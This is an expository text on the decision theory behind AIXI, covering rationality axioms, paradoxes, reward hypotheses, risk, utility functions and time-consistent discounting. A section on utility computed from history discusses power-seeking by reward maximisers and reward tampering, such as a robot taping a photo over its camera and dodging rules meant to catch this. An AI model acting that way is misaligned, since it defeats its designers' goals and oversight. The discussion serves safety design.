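Sunehag and Hutter compare two contracts by subtracting them, so the agent prefers $x$ to $y$ if it accepts $x-y$. The rows in the table of lever policies are contracts and can be compared this way. The adaptive policy earns 2 in state G and 0.5 in state B, and always pulling the safe lever earns 1 in both. The difference is (1, −0.5), or half of (2, −1), so an agent that accepts (2, −1) must prefer the adaptive policy. The worst-case agent violates symmetry because it would reject both (2, −1) and (−2, 1), since each might bring a loss.

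### Actions that affect events, and sequences of actions

In the theorem so far, the agent's choice affects its reward but not which event happens. Suppose it must now choose between action $a$ with contract $x$ and action $b$ with contract $y$, and the action may influence the event. Sunehag and Hutter treat the two actions as leading to two separate environments, and imagine observing one event in each. Preferring $a$ then means accepting a contract that pays $x_i-y_j$ when event $i$ happens in the first environment and event $j$ in the second. The expectation of this contract is

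$$\sum_i P(i\mid a)\,x_i-\sum_j P(j\mid b)\,y_j$$

so the agent acts on a separate set of probabilities for each action, as an environment in Hutter's sense requires.

This step is more a definition than a discovery, because only one of the two events actually takes place. It also makes the agent ignore any link between the events, just as AIμ ignores any link between the left and right levers when it has only one pull.

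A finite sequence of $T$ decisions again reduces to one choice of policy, with the whole sequence of percepts as the event.

Sunehag and Hutter describe the agent after some percepts have arrived by using contracts that are void unless those percepts occur. In the umbrella example, a dark sky followed by rain had probability 0.54, and a dark sky followed by a dry walk had 0.12. Before looking out of the window, the walker considers a contract that pays 1 for rain and costs 4 for a dry walk, but is void if the sky is clear. Its expectation is $0.54-4\cdot 0.12=0.06$, so the walker accepts it. If the cost is 5, the expectation is −0.06 and the walker rejects it. Sunehag and Hutter define the walker's decisions after seeing a dark sky to be these same decisions. The posterior probability of rain from Bayes' rule, about 0.82, leads to the same choices. Applied to a history $h_{<t}$, the definition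 gives an agent that maximises its expected total reward under the probabilities of future percepts, conditional on $h_{<t}$ and on its further actions.

### Infinitely many environments

AIXI considers infinitely many environments, so its contracts are infinite lists of rewards. The separation argument still works, but its conclusion depends on which lists the agent has to judge. If the agent has to judge only the lists whose rewards tend to zero, its beliefs are countably additive, and the value of a contract is an ordinary sum $\sum_i p_ix_i$. If it has to judge all bounded lists, the theorem guarantees only that its beliefs are finitely additive.

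Finite additivity permits some strange agents. One of them values a contract by the limit of its rewards, wherever a limit exists. It gladly takes a contract that costs 1 in each of the first million environments and pays 1 in all the rest, and it gives every single environment probability zero. (Sunehag and Hutter's version of this example needs a small repair. Their agent accepts every contract with a limit of at least zero, and so would accept −1, −½, −⅓ and so on, a loss in every environment, which their own conditions forbid. The example works if an ordinary weighted sum breaks the ties.)

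An extra condition, monotonicity, excludes such agents. It requires that, for any bounded contract and every large enough $N$, the agent make the same decision when all rewards after the $N$th are replaced with zeros. The agent that looks only at limits violates this condition, because every contract shortened this way has the limit zero. With monotonicity, the agent again decides by the ordinary sum. The same holds without monotonicity if the agent must also judge certain unbounded contracts, but then its probabilities must shrink fast enough to keep the sums finite.

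Now let the events be the environments $\nu$ themselves. Sunehag and Hutter assume that total reward is always finite and never negative, and that every environment offers some positive reward to some policy. Each policy $\pi$ is then a contract that pays $V^\pi_\nu$ in environment $\nu$. A rational and monotone agent has weights $w(\nu)\ge 0$ and chooses

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu$$

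This sum is the value of $\pi$ under the mixture $\xi$, so the agent does the same maximisation as AIXI.

The same choices can also be described in terms of relative reward, the share of the attainable reward that a policy collects. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the highest value any policy achieves in $\nu$, and let $p(\nu)=w(\nu)V^*_\nu$. The sum above then equals $\sum_\nu p(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu/V^*_\nu$, which is an expected relative reward once the $p(\nu)$ are scaled to sum to 1. In the two-round lever example, the highest totals are 2 in state G and 1 in state B, so weights of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.8 and 0.6, or about 0.57 and 0.43 after scaling. The adaptive policy collects all of the attainable reward in G and half of it in B, for an expected share of about 0.79. Always pulling the safe lever gives about 0.71.

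An observer who saw only this agent's choice of policy could not tell whether it gives G a probability of 0.4 and cares about reward, or 0.57 and cares about relative reward. The theorem yields a unique probability only if we first assume that a unit of reward counts equally in every environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raise a similar doubt about Savage's theorem, whose derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Because the attainable reward changes over time, an agent that updates $p$ by Bayes' rule may also later begin to act differently from one that updates $w$.

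### What the derivation assumes

The combination condition is implausible for money. Someone may accept a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 and sensibly refuse the same toss at a thousand times the stakes, because a large loss would hurt more than a large win would help. The condition makes sense only if the rewards already measure utility on a linear scale. *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* (2018), which studies similar contracts called gambles, explicitly derives one of its coherence axioms from the assumption of a linear utility scale. Sunehag and Hutter therefore explain why an agent whose rewards are linear in utility should have probabilities, but not why its rewards should measure what is worth having, or why it should care about expected reward if they don't.

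Completeness is also a strong demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who doesn't prefer a military career to the priesthood, or the priesthood to a military career. If they considered the two equally good, a slightly higher military salary would make them prefer the military, but it doesn't. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a set of utility functions, instead of a single one, can represent incomplete preferences of this kind.

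AIXI's rewards are numbers, so it can always compare two outcomes, but its beliefs can still leave gaps in its preferences between gambles. Suppose an agent accepts (2, −1), rejects (1, −1) and has no further views about the levers. Any $p$ from ⅓ to ½ fits these choices, so the expectation of (3, −2) could be anything from −⅓ to ½. Adding 0.1 to both rewards doesn't settle whether to accept, though it would for an agent with $p=0.4$. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) develops a theory of preference for such agents and compares gambles by subtraction, as Sunehag and Hutter do.

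An agent with a single task may not need to fill the gaps. Accepting (2, −1) is enough to make the adaptive policy at least as good as the other five, without an exact probability. Sunehag and Hutter agree that a decision maker with one task can manage with qualitative beliefs, such as that one pizza company is more likely than another to deliver on time. They get exact probabilities by requiring the agent to judge every possible reward structure, including many that no policy could produce.

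The later paper *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) defends completeness as part of the setting, since an agent that receives an offer must either accept or decline it. But an agent unsure about (3, −2) can decline both it and (−3, 2). The agent has then made a decision each time, but no single probability fits its decisions, because they violate symmetry. Forcing a choice therefore makes symmetry the disputed assumption instead of completeness. The 2015 paper weakens symmetry in the opposite direction, to allow for optimistic agents that act on a set of probabilities.

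Learning requires a further assumption, because the four conditions constrain an agent's decisions only at one time. An agent could satisfy them both before and after seeing a dark sky and still change its probabilities in any way in between. Bayes' rule comes from the definition that carries the earlier decisions over. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, make this assumption explicit by adding a principle of time consistency, under which an observation that agrees with the agent's chosen prediction gives it no reason to change that prediction. They show that the relative weights of all hypotheses that still fit the data must then stay the same, as they do under conditioning. Without the principle, they write, the agent could later revise its initial beliefs.

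### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Many people have clear preferences that violate the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known case in 1952. A lottery has 100 equally likely tickets, and the prizes are in thousands of dollars:

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| II | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| III | 500 | 500 | 0 |
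| IV | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Most people prefer I to II, because I is certain, and IV to III, because the chances of winning are similar and the prize is much larger. No utility function allows both preferences, because if the utility of nothing is 0, the first requires $0.11\,u(500)>0.1\,u(2500)$ and the second requires the reverse inequality.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When a winning bet pays $100, most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet with the known probability.

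Both patterns violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs differ only in an outcome that both bets in a pair share. In Allais's table, the last column is the same for I and II, and the same for III and IV. In Ellsberg's, yellow pays nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second, whichever bet one chooses. Sunehag and Hutter's agent cannot have either pattern, because they define preference by subtracting one contract from another. Subtraction cancels whatever the contracts share, so I minus II is the same contract as III minus IV. Anyone who finds Allais's choices reasonable will reject this use of subtraction before considering the four conditions.

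Savage himself first chose I and IV. After seeing the conflict, he switched from IV to III and wrote that he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee reply that the axioms required him only to make the two choices agree, so he could equally have kept IV and switched from I to II. Faced with Ellsberg's urn, Savage again wanted to violate his own principle. Howard Raiffa also wanted to violate it and felt guilty about it, while Paul Samuelson didn't violate it.

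A stronger defence of the axioms combines the bets. If a single draw settles both of Allais's choices, then I and IV together pay 500, 3,000 and 500 in the three columns, and so do II and III together. Someone who strictly prefers I and IV therefore seems to prefer one package to another with identical payoffs. Pawitan and Lee use the same approach to construct a sure loss for Ellsberg's urn. A person who dislikes unknown odds might sell the bet on black for $30 and the bet on "red or yellow" for $65. The buyer pays $95 and is certain to collect $100, so the seller loses $5 whatever is drawn. This is a good argument against making both choices on one draw, but it doesn't apply to a person who faces only one of them. The argument also relies on adding bets together, as the combination condition does, and Sunehag and Hutter (2015) point out that an agent choosing in sequence does not accept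 several bets at a time.

One can also keep expected utility and describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing with bet II includes the regret of having turned down a certain $500,000, so it may be worse than winning nothing with bet IV. But with enough extra detail, any choices will satisfy the axioms. This approach is also unavailable to AIXI, because its rewards include regret only if the environment supplies it.

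Other theorists change the decision rule. For Ellsberg's urn, an agent can find each bet's lowest expected utility across all possible proportions of black balls, then choose the bet for which it is highest. If winning has a utility of 1, the lowest values are ⅓ for red, 0 for black, ⅔ for "black or yellow" and ⅓ for "red or yellow", so the agent makes the usual choices.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can accommodate the usual preferences in Allais's bets, I over II and IV over III. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. With $r(p)=p^2$, which gives less weight to unlikely gains, and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, bet I is worth 1 and bet II is worth $0.99^2+0.1^2=0.9901$, while bet III is worth $0.11^2=0.0121$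 and bet IV is worth $2\cdot 0.1^2=0.02$.

Agents that follow such rules can turn down free information and make plans that they later want to abandon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this instability over time as the most widely discussed worry about them. For a long-lived agent, it seems a more serious problem than breaking an axiom is in itself.

Sunehag and Hutter accept that expected utility fails as a description of people, but recommend it as a design principle for artificial agents. This answers objections based on how people behave. It is less persuasive to a designer who would give up some expected reward to guarantee a minimum reward, because this designer disagrees with the axioms themselves.

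### No particular prior

Every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 satisfies the four conditions in the lever example. With $p=0.4$, the adaptive policy has a higher expected total than always pulling the safe lever. With $p=0.2$, its expected total is 0.8, so always pulling the safe lever is better. Agents with either value are rational by this standard, whatever state the world is in. So is an agent with $p=0$, which will never try the risky lever even if that lever always gives a reward. Savage's postulates are equally permissive, and Pawitan and Lee find it curious that he didn't discuss how to choose a prior for statistical work.

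The axioms therefore lead to a Bayes-optimal agent for some mixture, not to AIXI in particular. Sunehag and Hutter's papers can obscure this because they also call the general case AIXI. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* gets from the general case to AIXI in particular by adding computability and indifference to the principles of rationality and time consistency. Computability means that the hypotheses are programs, and indifference sets their initial weights by treating both outcomes of each binary choice in a code as equally likely.

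The probabilities then depend heavily on the code, as their own example shows. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot probability ½ and each fruit ¼. A code with one symbol for each object gives each a probability of ⅓. In AIXI, the universal Turing machine serves as the code, and the 2015 paper acknowledges that the choice of prior can never be fully objective.

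## Choosing the utility function, the horizon and the discount

Hutter defines utility as the sum of all the rewards in the agent's life. The axioms for known probabilities also allow other functions of the history, which give agents that act differently on the same beliefs. If the agent has no fixed last cycle, the sum may be infinite, so the definition needs a horizon or a set of weights for rewards at different times.

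### What a sum of rewards can express

A reward of 1 adds the same amount to the sum whether it arrives in cycle 5 or cycle 5,000, and regardless of the rewards before it. Since the agent maximises the expected sum, it is indifferent between a sure reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.

In 2004 Richard Sutton conjectured that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. This conjecture, called the reward hypothesis, is hard to assess without a definition of a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language and preferences to their meanings. On this view, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that rank all policies the same way express the same goal. Assessing the hypothesis then requires working out which preferences rewards can express.

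Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take goals to be preferences among lotteries over finite histories. If a reward may depend on the whole history, the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern are enough. They guarantee a utility $u$, and the agent can receive in each cycle the amount by which its utility has just changed:

$$r_t=u(h_{1:t})-u(h_{<t})$$

Over a lifetime these differences add up to $u(h_{1:m})$ minus a constant, so maximising their expected sum maximises expected utility. But whatever computes the rewards has to remember everything that has happened.

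Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoids this by using Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Markov rewards can't express every goal. Suppose a diner eats pizza or pasta on each of two evenings and wants variety. The second evening's reward must be higher for pasta if the diner had pizza on the first evening, and higher for pizza if the diner had pasta. A Markov reward can't meet both conditions, because it depends only on the second evening's dish.

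### The extra axioms behind Markov rewards

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) looked for the axioms that rule out goals like the diner's. In their setting, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Their axiom of memorylessness requires that an agent's preference between two futures from the same state not depend on how it reached that state. The diner violates this axiom because the better dish on the second evening depends on what was eaten on the first.

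Write $c$ for the events of one step and $c\cdot h$ for that step followed by $h$. Under memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries over what follows $c$ in the same way whether or not $c$ comes first. Utilities are unique except for their unit and zero point, so placing $c$ in front can only change those two things:

$$u(c\cdot h)=r(c)+\gamma(c)\,u(h),\qquad \gamma(c)>0$$

Each step thus has a reward and a factor that multiplies the utility of everything after it. To get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. It implies that an agent must be indifferent between a coin toss for $c\cdot h$ or nothing and a coin toss for $c$ alone or $h$ alone. In terms of utility, this means $\tfrac12[r(c)+\gamma(c)u(h)]=\tfrac12[r(c)+u(h)]$, so $\gamma(c)=1$ unless $u(h)=0$.

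Bowling and colleagues use a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference, that covers discounted and undiscounted sums. For any lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories, the agent must satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(c)}(c\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(c)}{1+\gamma(c)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(c)}(c\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(c)}{1+\gamma(c)}A$$

where $\gamma(c)$ lies between 0 and 1. The axiom amounts to requiring that a step in front multiply the difference in value between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(c)$. If $c$ is a day's delay and $\gamma(c)=1$, a traveller with an even chance of a splendid trip or a dull one must not care which of the two the delay would precede. Bowling and colleagues proved, with a version in the proof checker Lean, that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four exactly when they maximise an expected sum of Markov rewards with discount $\gamma(c)$.

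These utilities apply to finite histories, so comparing policies that run forever requires a further convention. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, from some length on, its histories are always at least as good. Some pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. For example, if one policy earns 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on, its running total alternates between 2 and 0, so it never stays ahead of or behind a policy that earns 1 once and nothing afterwards. Abel and Ho call the convention a natural choice, but only one of several.

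Cole Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that results of this kind typically rest on Markov assumptions that don't hold for AIXI. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, whereas AIXI's environments can depend on everything since the first cycle. Bowling and colleagues allow such environments, but their fifth axiom still requires that the reward for a step not depend on earlier steps. An environment in Hutter's sense can violate this axiom, for example by rewarding the diner for pasta only after pizza.

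Hutter treats the whole history as the state, which restores the Markov property. But then only one path leads from the start to each state, so an axiom about different paths to the same state rules out no preferences among complete histories. For a finite lifetime, a sum of rewards therefore doesn't limit what AIXI can pursue, if the environment sends the right rewards.

An agent often needs less than the whole history. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that suffices for a given set of preferences. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every common plan for the future, and remain so after every common next step. The resulting memory may be as simple as a person's wealth or habits.

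### Attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent can take 45 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. If its utility is the total it receives, the gamble has an expected utility of 50, which is more than 45, so the agent gambles. If its utility is the square root of the total, the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 10=5$ and the sure payment has a utility of $\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$, so the agent takes the sure payment. It would prefer any sure payment above 25 to the gamble, because $\sqrt{25}=5$.

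The second agent's choice also depends on what it already has:

| Utility | Gamble | Sure 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | **50** | 45 |
| Square root, starting from 0 | 5 | **6.71** |
| Square root, starting from 300 | **18.66** | 18.57 |

When the agent already has 300, the square root is nearly straight over the range of totals the gamble could produce, so the agent takes the gamble for its higher average. It needs to remember only its running total.

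Risk attitude can also change the best policy for the levers, even when the agent's beliefs about them stay the same. In the two-round example, the adaptive policy, with totals of 2 or 0.5, beat the safe lever's sure total of 1. If utility is the square root of the total, the adaptive policy's expected utility is only $0.4\cdot 1.414+0.6\cdot 0.707\approx 0.99$, compared with 1 for always pulling the safe lever, which becomes the best policy.

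AIXI is risk-neutral in its rewards by definition, but its designer can make it risk-averse about money by having the environment send the change in the square root of the agent's money as the reward. A payment of 100 would then give a reward of 10 to an agent that starts with nothing, and about 2.68 to one that starts with 300.

Some cautious goals can't be expressed as maximising expected utility. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a first reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total with a penalty for variance. If the penalty is three times the variance, always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the agent does better by choosing 0 whenever its first reward was 1. Bowling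 and colleagues attribute this to a violation of their new axiom and say that more memory can repair it. That works for this example, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom in general, because variance includes the square of an average and so is not itself an average over outcomes.

### AIXI with a general utility function

If the designer wants a utility other than the sum of rewards, the simplest change to AIXI is to put it where the sum used to be:

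$$a_t:=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}u(h_{1:m})\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The beliefs and the alternation of averages and maxima stay the same when the utility function changes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses a related scheme that gives every finite history a utility between 0 and 1 and discounts later utilities. AIXI is then the special case in which the utility comes from the reward.

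Wyeth and Hutter extended the definition to lives without end. Their agent maximises

$$V^\pi_{\xi,u}=\mathbf{E}^\pi_\xi\left[u(h_{1:\infty})\right]$$

where $u$ assigns a number to each infinite history (and to histories that end early, if the agent's hypotheses allow for them). They require $u$ to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of a history settles its utility to any desired precision. Formally, the highest and lowest utilities among all continuations of $h_{1:n}$ must both approach $u(h_{1:\infty})$ as $n$ grows.

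A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward in cycle $t$ has weight $0.9^t$, everything after cycle 100 can add at most $0.9^{101}/(1-0.9)$, or about 0.0002. A utility function that assigns 1 if the agent ever finds a cure and 0 otherwise doesn't meet it, because the agent could still succeed after any finite period of failure.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a discontinuous utility function leaves an agent with no optimal policy. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. It receives a reward of $1-1/t$ the first time it takes action 1, in cycle $t$, and no other reward. Waiting until cycle 10 to take action 1 yields 0.9, and waiting until cycle 100 yields 0.99. Every policy that takes action 1 at some point therefore does worse than one that takes it a cycle later, and a policy that never takes it gets 0. The utility is discontinuous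 at the history in which the agent always waits, because that history has utility 0 but each of its finite beginnings has continuations with utilities close to 1.

Alex Mennen described nearly the same example in a 2012 post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, and showed that an agent that always takes the action with the highest attainable limit would wait forever. To keep such a utility, Mennen suggests choosing a small $\varepsilon$ at the start, picking any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that limit, and following it permanently. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent could commit to acting in cycle 101. Discounting is another remedy. If the payoff is also multiplied by 0.99 each cycle, acting in cycle 10 is at least as good as acting in any later cycle.

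If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy always exists. There are finitely many histories and actions up to any given cycle, so every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence whose members agree up to later and later cycles. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the best attainable value, and let $\pi$ be the limit of such a subsequence. Because the distant future has little effect on a continuous utility, the value of $\pi$ equals the limit of those values, so $\pi$ is optimal.

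### Utility computed from the history and reward received

The environment determines a reward, but the designer fixes a utility function $u(h)$ in advance, and the agent applies it to its history $h$ of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter's agent can therefore receive observations without a reward signal. One reason they give for removing the signal is that an agent that maximises received reward would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards its creators choose to give.

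Mennen traces the problem to the input channel. AIXI maximises the numbers that arrive there, so if it can tamper with the channel, it will arrange to receive high numbers instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. Computing utility from the history helps only partly. A robot whose utility is the number of camera images that show a tidy room can maximise it by taping a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. Since the history includes actions, the designer can subtract utility for actions that look like taping, but the robot then has reason to find a way of covering the lens that the rule misses.

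Mennen proposes to give utilities to programs. In AIXI's formula, each program $q$ that fits the percepts represents a whole world, including the parts the agent can't see. The sum of rewards can move inside the sum over programs, where a utility $u(q,a_{1:m})$ can replace it:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program in which the room is tidy and a program in which a photograph covers the lens can produce the same images but have different utilities. If the utility function distinguishes the two programs, the robot gains nothing from the photograph. Mennen concludes that this agent would have no reason to tamper with its input. The designer's task becomes much harder, however, because tidiness has to be defined for every program that might represent the world, including those with nothing that resembles a room. Utility can also depend on a program's inner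 workings, so two programs that always respond alike may count as different environments, whereas Hutter's functional form treats them as the same one.

The designer can also keep the reward channel but base the rewards on better information. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals that depend on the agent's own observations from goals that depend on the observations of a designer, who may see more than the agent does. A designer in the room would not reward the agent for the photograph. The agent's utility is still the reward it receives, so this protection lasts only while the designer controls the channel.

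### Horizons and discounts

For an agent with a known last cycle $m$, the plain sum of rewards is well defined. But the designer may not know the agent's lifetime, and Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Letting $m$ grow without limit doesn't remove it. In one of his examples, an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days can then take $l$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only about 73 days of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent works for the first 100. The holiday starts later as the lifetime grows, and in the limit the agent works forever and receives no reward.

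Another defect of maximising the average reward per cycle is that no finite number of cycles affects the average over infinitely many. The agent can therefore behave arbitrarily badly for the first million cycles and still count as optimal.

The usual solution is to weight rewards by when they arrive. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent gives, in cycle $k$, to a reward in cycle $t$. The value of a policy from cycle $k$ on is then

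$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})=\mathbf{E}^\pi_\nu\Bigl[\,\sum_{t=k}^{\infty}d^k_t\,r_t\;\Big|\;h_{<k}\Bigr]$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, compare the common choices. The table gives an example of each, with the weight of a reward ten cycles ahead relative to an immediate one, first for an agent in cycle 1 and then for an agent in cycle 100:

| Discount | Weight $d^k_t$ | In cycle 1 | In cycle 100 | Time-consistent |
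|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, $m=105$ | 1 if $t\le m$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Sliding horizon, $H=5$ | 1 if $t-k<H$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma^t$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1$ | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | 0.09 | 0.09 | No |
| Power, $\beta=2$ | $t^{-\beta}$ | 0.008 | 0.83 | Yes |

Geometric discounting suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$ and doesn't care what happens after it dies. It also matches a constant interest rate. Hutter objects that it introduces a new arbitrary time scale of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, so a designer who didn't know which $m$ to choose has the same problem with $\gamma$.

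With power discounting, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. If $\beta$ is only slightly above 1, a reward's weight halves when the agent's age roughly doubles, so the agent looks about 10 cycles ahead in cycle 10 and 1,000 ahead in cycle 1,000. Hutter compares this to people, who at age $k$ seldom plan for more than the next $k$ years. A growing horizon also gives the agent more time to benefit from what it learns, which matters for exploration in the long run.

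In 2003 Hutter favoured a more extreme version, with weight $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number $t$. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. An environment can still make such an agent arbitrarily impatient by giving smaller rewards later, but it can't as easily make a short-sighted agent patient.

One can also drop the discount weights and consider only environments in which the total reward is finite. Lattimore and Hutter grant that this allows more complex preferences about timing, because each environment can have its own. They keep an explicit discount because it lets the designer control how short-sighted the agent is.

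### When plans stay consistent

Many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but after 30 days prefer \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic weights with $\kappa=1$ reproduce this reversal. At first the \$110 is worth $110/32\approx 3.44$ and the \$100 is worth $100/31\approx 3.23$. Thirty days later they are worth $110/2=55$ and 100. Geometric weights can't reproduce it, because one day's delay always reduces a payment's value by the same proportion.

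Lattimore and Hutter call a family of discount vectors $d^1,d^2,\ldots$ time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the policy that is best by the weights of an earlier cycle is also best by the weights of a later one. They proved that this holds exactly when each later vector is a rescaling of the first:

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

Rescaling all the weights multiplies the value of every policy by the same positive number, so the best policy stays the best.

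For the other direction, suppose the environment offers a single choice, between a reward of $r_1$ in cycle $t_1$ and a reward of $r_2$ in cycle $t_2$. If $d^1_{t_1}r_1=d^1_{t_2}r_2$, an agent using the first vector is indifferent, and a slight increase in either reward tips the choice. A consistent agent must tip at the same point in cycle $k$, so $d^k_{t_1}r_1=d^k_{t_2}r_2$. The ratio of the two weights is therefore the same in both vectors. This holds for every pair of later cycles, and since the pairs overlap, a single factor $\alpha_k$ must relate the two vectors in all of these cycles.

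The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay $t-k$, geometric discounting is the only consistent kind. This follows from the theorem. For such weights $d^2_{t+1}=d^1_t$, and by the theorem $d^2_{t+1}=\alpha_2 d^1_{t+1}$, so each weight is the previous one divided by $\alpha_2$. If weights may also depend on the agent's age, any single list of weights is consistent, as long as the agent keeps each weight attached to a fixed date.

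Lattimore and Hutter also constructed an environment that shows how much reward an agent can lose through inconsistency. In each cycle the agent moves right or up. Moving up after $t$ moves to the right gives a one-time reward of $(t+1)/(t+2)$, and moving right gives none. An agent with a sliding horizon of two cycles can get ½ now or ⅔ in the next cycle, so it moves right and plans to move up next. In the next cycle it can get ⅔ now or ¾ one cycle later, so it moves right again. The same happens in every later cycle, so the agent never moves up and never gets a reward.

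A geometric agent with $\gamma=0.9$ values the options like this at the start:

| Moves right first | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | **0.6075** |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.5832 |

It plans to collect at $t=2$, and at $t=2$ it still prefers to do so, because ¾ now is better than $0.9\cdot\tfrac45=0.72$ from waiting another cycle. An agent with a fixed lifetime of two cycles also does better than the postponer. It moves right in its first cycle and collects ⅔ in its last.

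Here the agent has a best plan in every cycle but abandons it in the next, whereas in Wyeth and Hutter's example no best policy exists. A horizon that grows with the agent's age doesn't prevent this problem if it is a sharp cut-off. Hutter had suggested looking ahead a fixed multiple of the agent's age as a substitute for power discounting, but an agent in cycle $k$ that considers the next $2k$ cycles will also move right forever.

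Small inconsistencies in the discount do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bounded the agent's loss, measured with its first discount vector, using the sum of the differences between the vectors it uses over time. Rounding errors in a geometric discount therefore cause little loss, as does cutting off a consistent discount at a great depth. Programs for games such as chess usually search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a sliding horizon, but this seldom does much harm in practice. Lattimore and Hutter presume that few games have rewards like those in the example.

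An agent that knows its preferences are inconsistent over time can plan around its future choices, treating its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose that in cycle 1 it gives cycles 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2, but in cycle 2 it will give cycles 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 now, worth 8, or wait and choose in cycle 2 between the reward sequences 1, 3, 0 and 1, 1, 3. By its present weights, these are worth 5 and 9, so it prefers the second. In cycle 2, however, it will value the remaining rewards at $3\cdot 3=9$ and $3\cdot 1+1\cdot 3=6$ and choose the first. Since waiting would therefore be worth only 5 by its present weights, it should take the 4 now.

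Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under their assumptions, there is always a policy from which no later version of the agent would want to deviate alone. There may be more than one. The two-cycle agent in the postponement example has two, one that collects ½ at once and one that collects ⅔ after a single move. Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a general way to choose between such policies as another reason to use a consistent discount from the start.

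An agent that discounts each of its goals consistently can still be inconsistent over time when it maximises their sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a person who values play at 0.5 per day with $\gamma=0.5$ and work at 0.3 per day with $\gamma=0.9$. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, and playing today and working from tomorrow on is worth $0.5+0.9\cdot 3=3.2$, which is more than playing for two days first. So the person plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but the same calculation leads them to postpone work again each day, and they end up playing forever, the worst of these options.

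Pitis proved that if the goals have different discounts, no Markov reward can in general combine them while satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, time consistency, and indifference between options that are equally good for every goal. The solution is to keep track of how much time has passed. If the person permanently fixes today's weights, a day of play tomorrow is worth $0.5\cdot 0.5=0.25$ and a day of work $0.3\cdot 0.9=0.27$, so tomorrow the person works. AIXI can follow such a scheme because its rewards may depend on the whole history, and therefore on the date.

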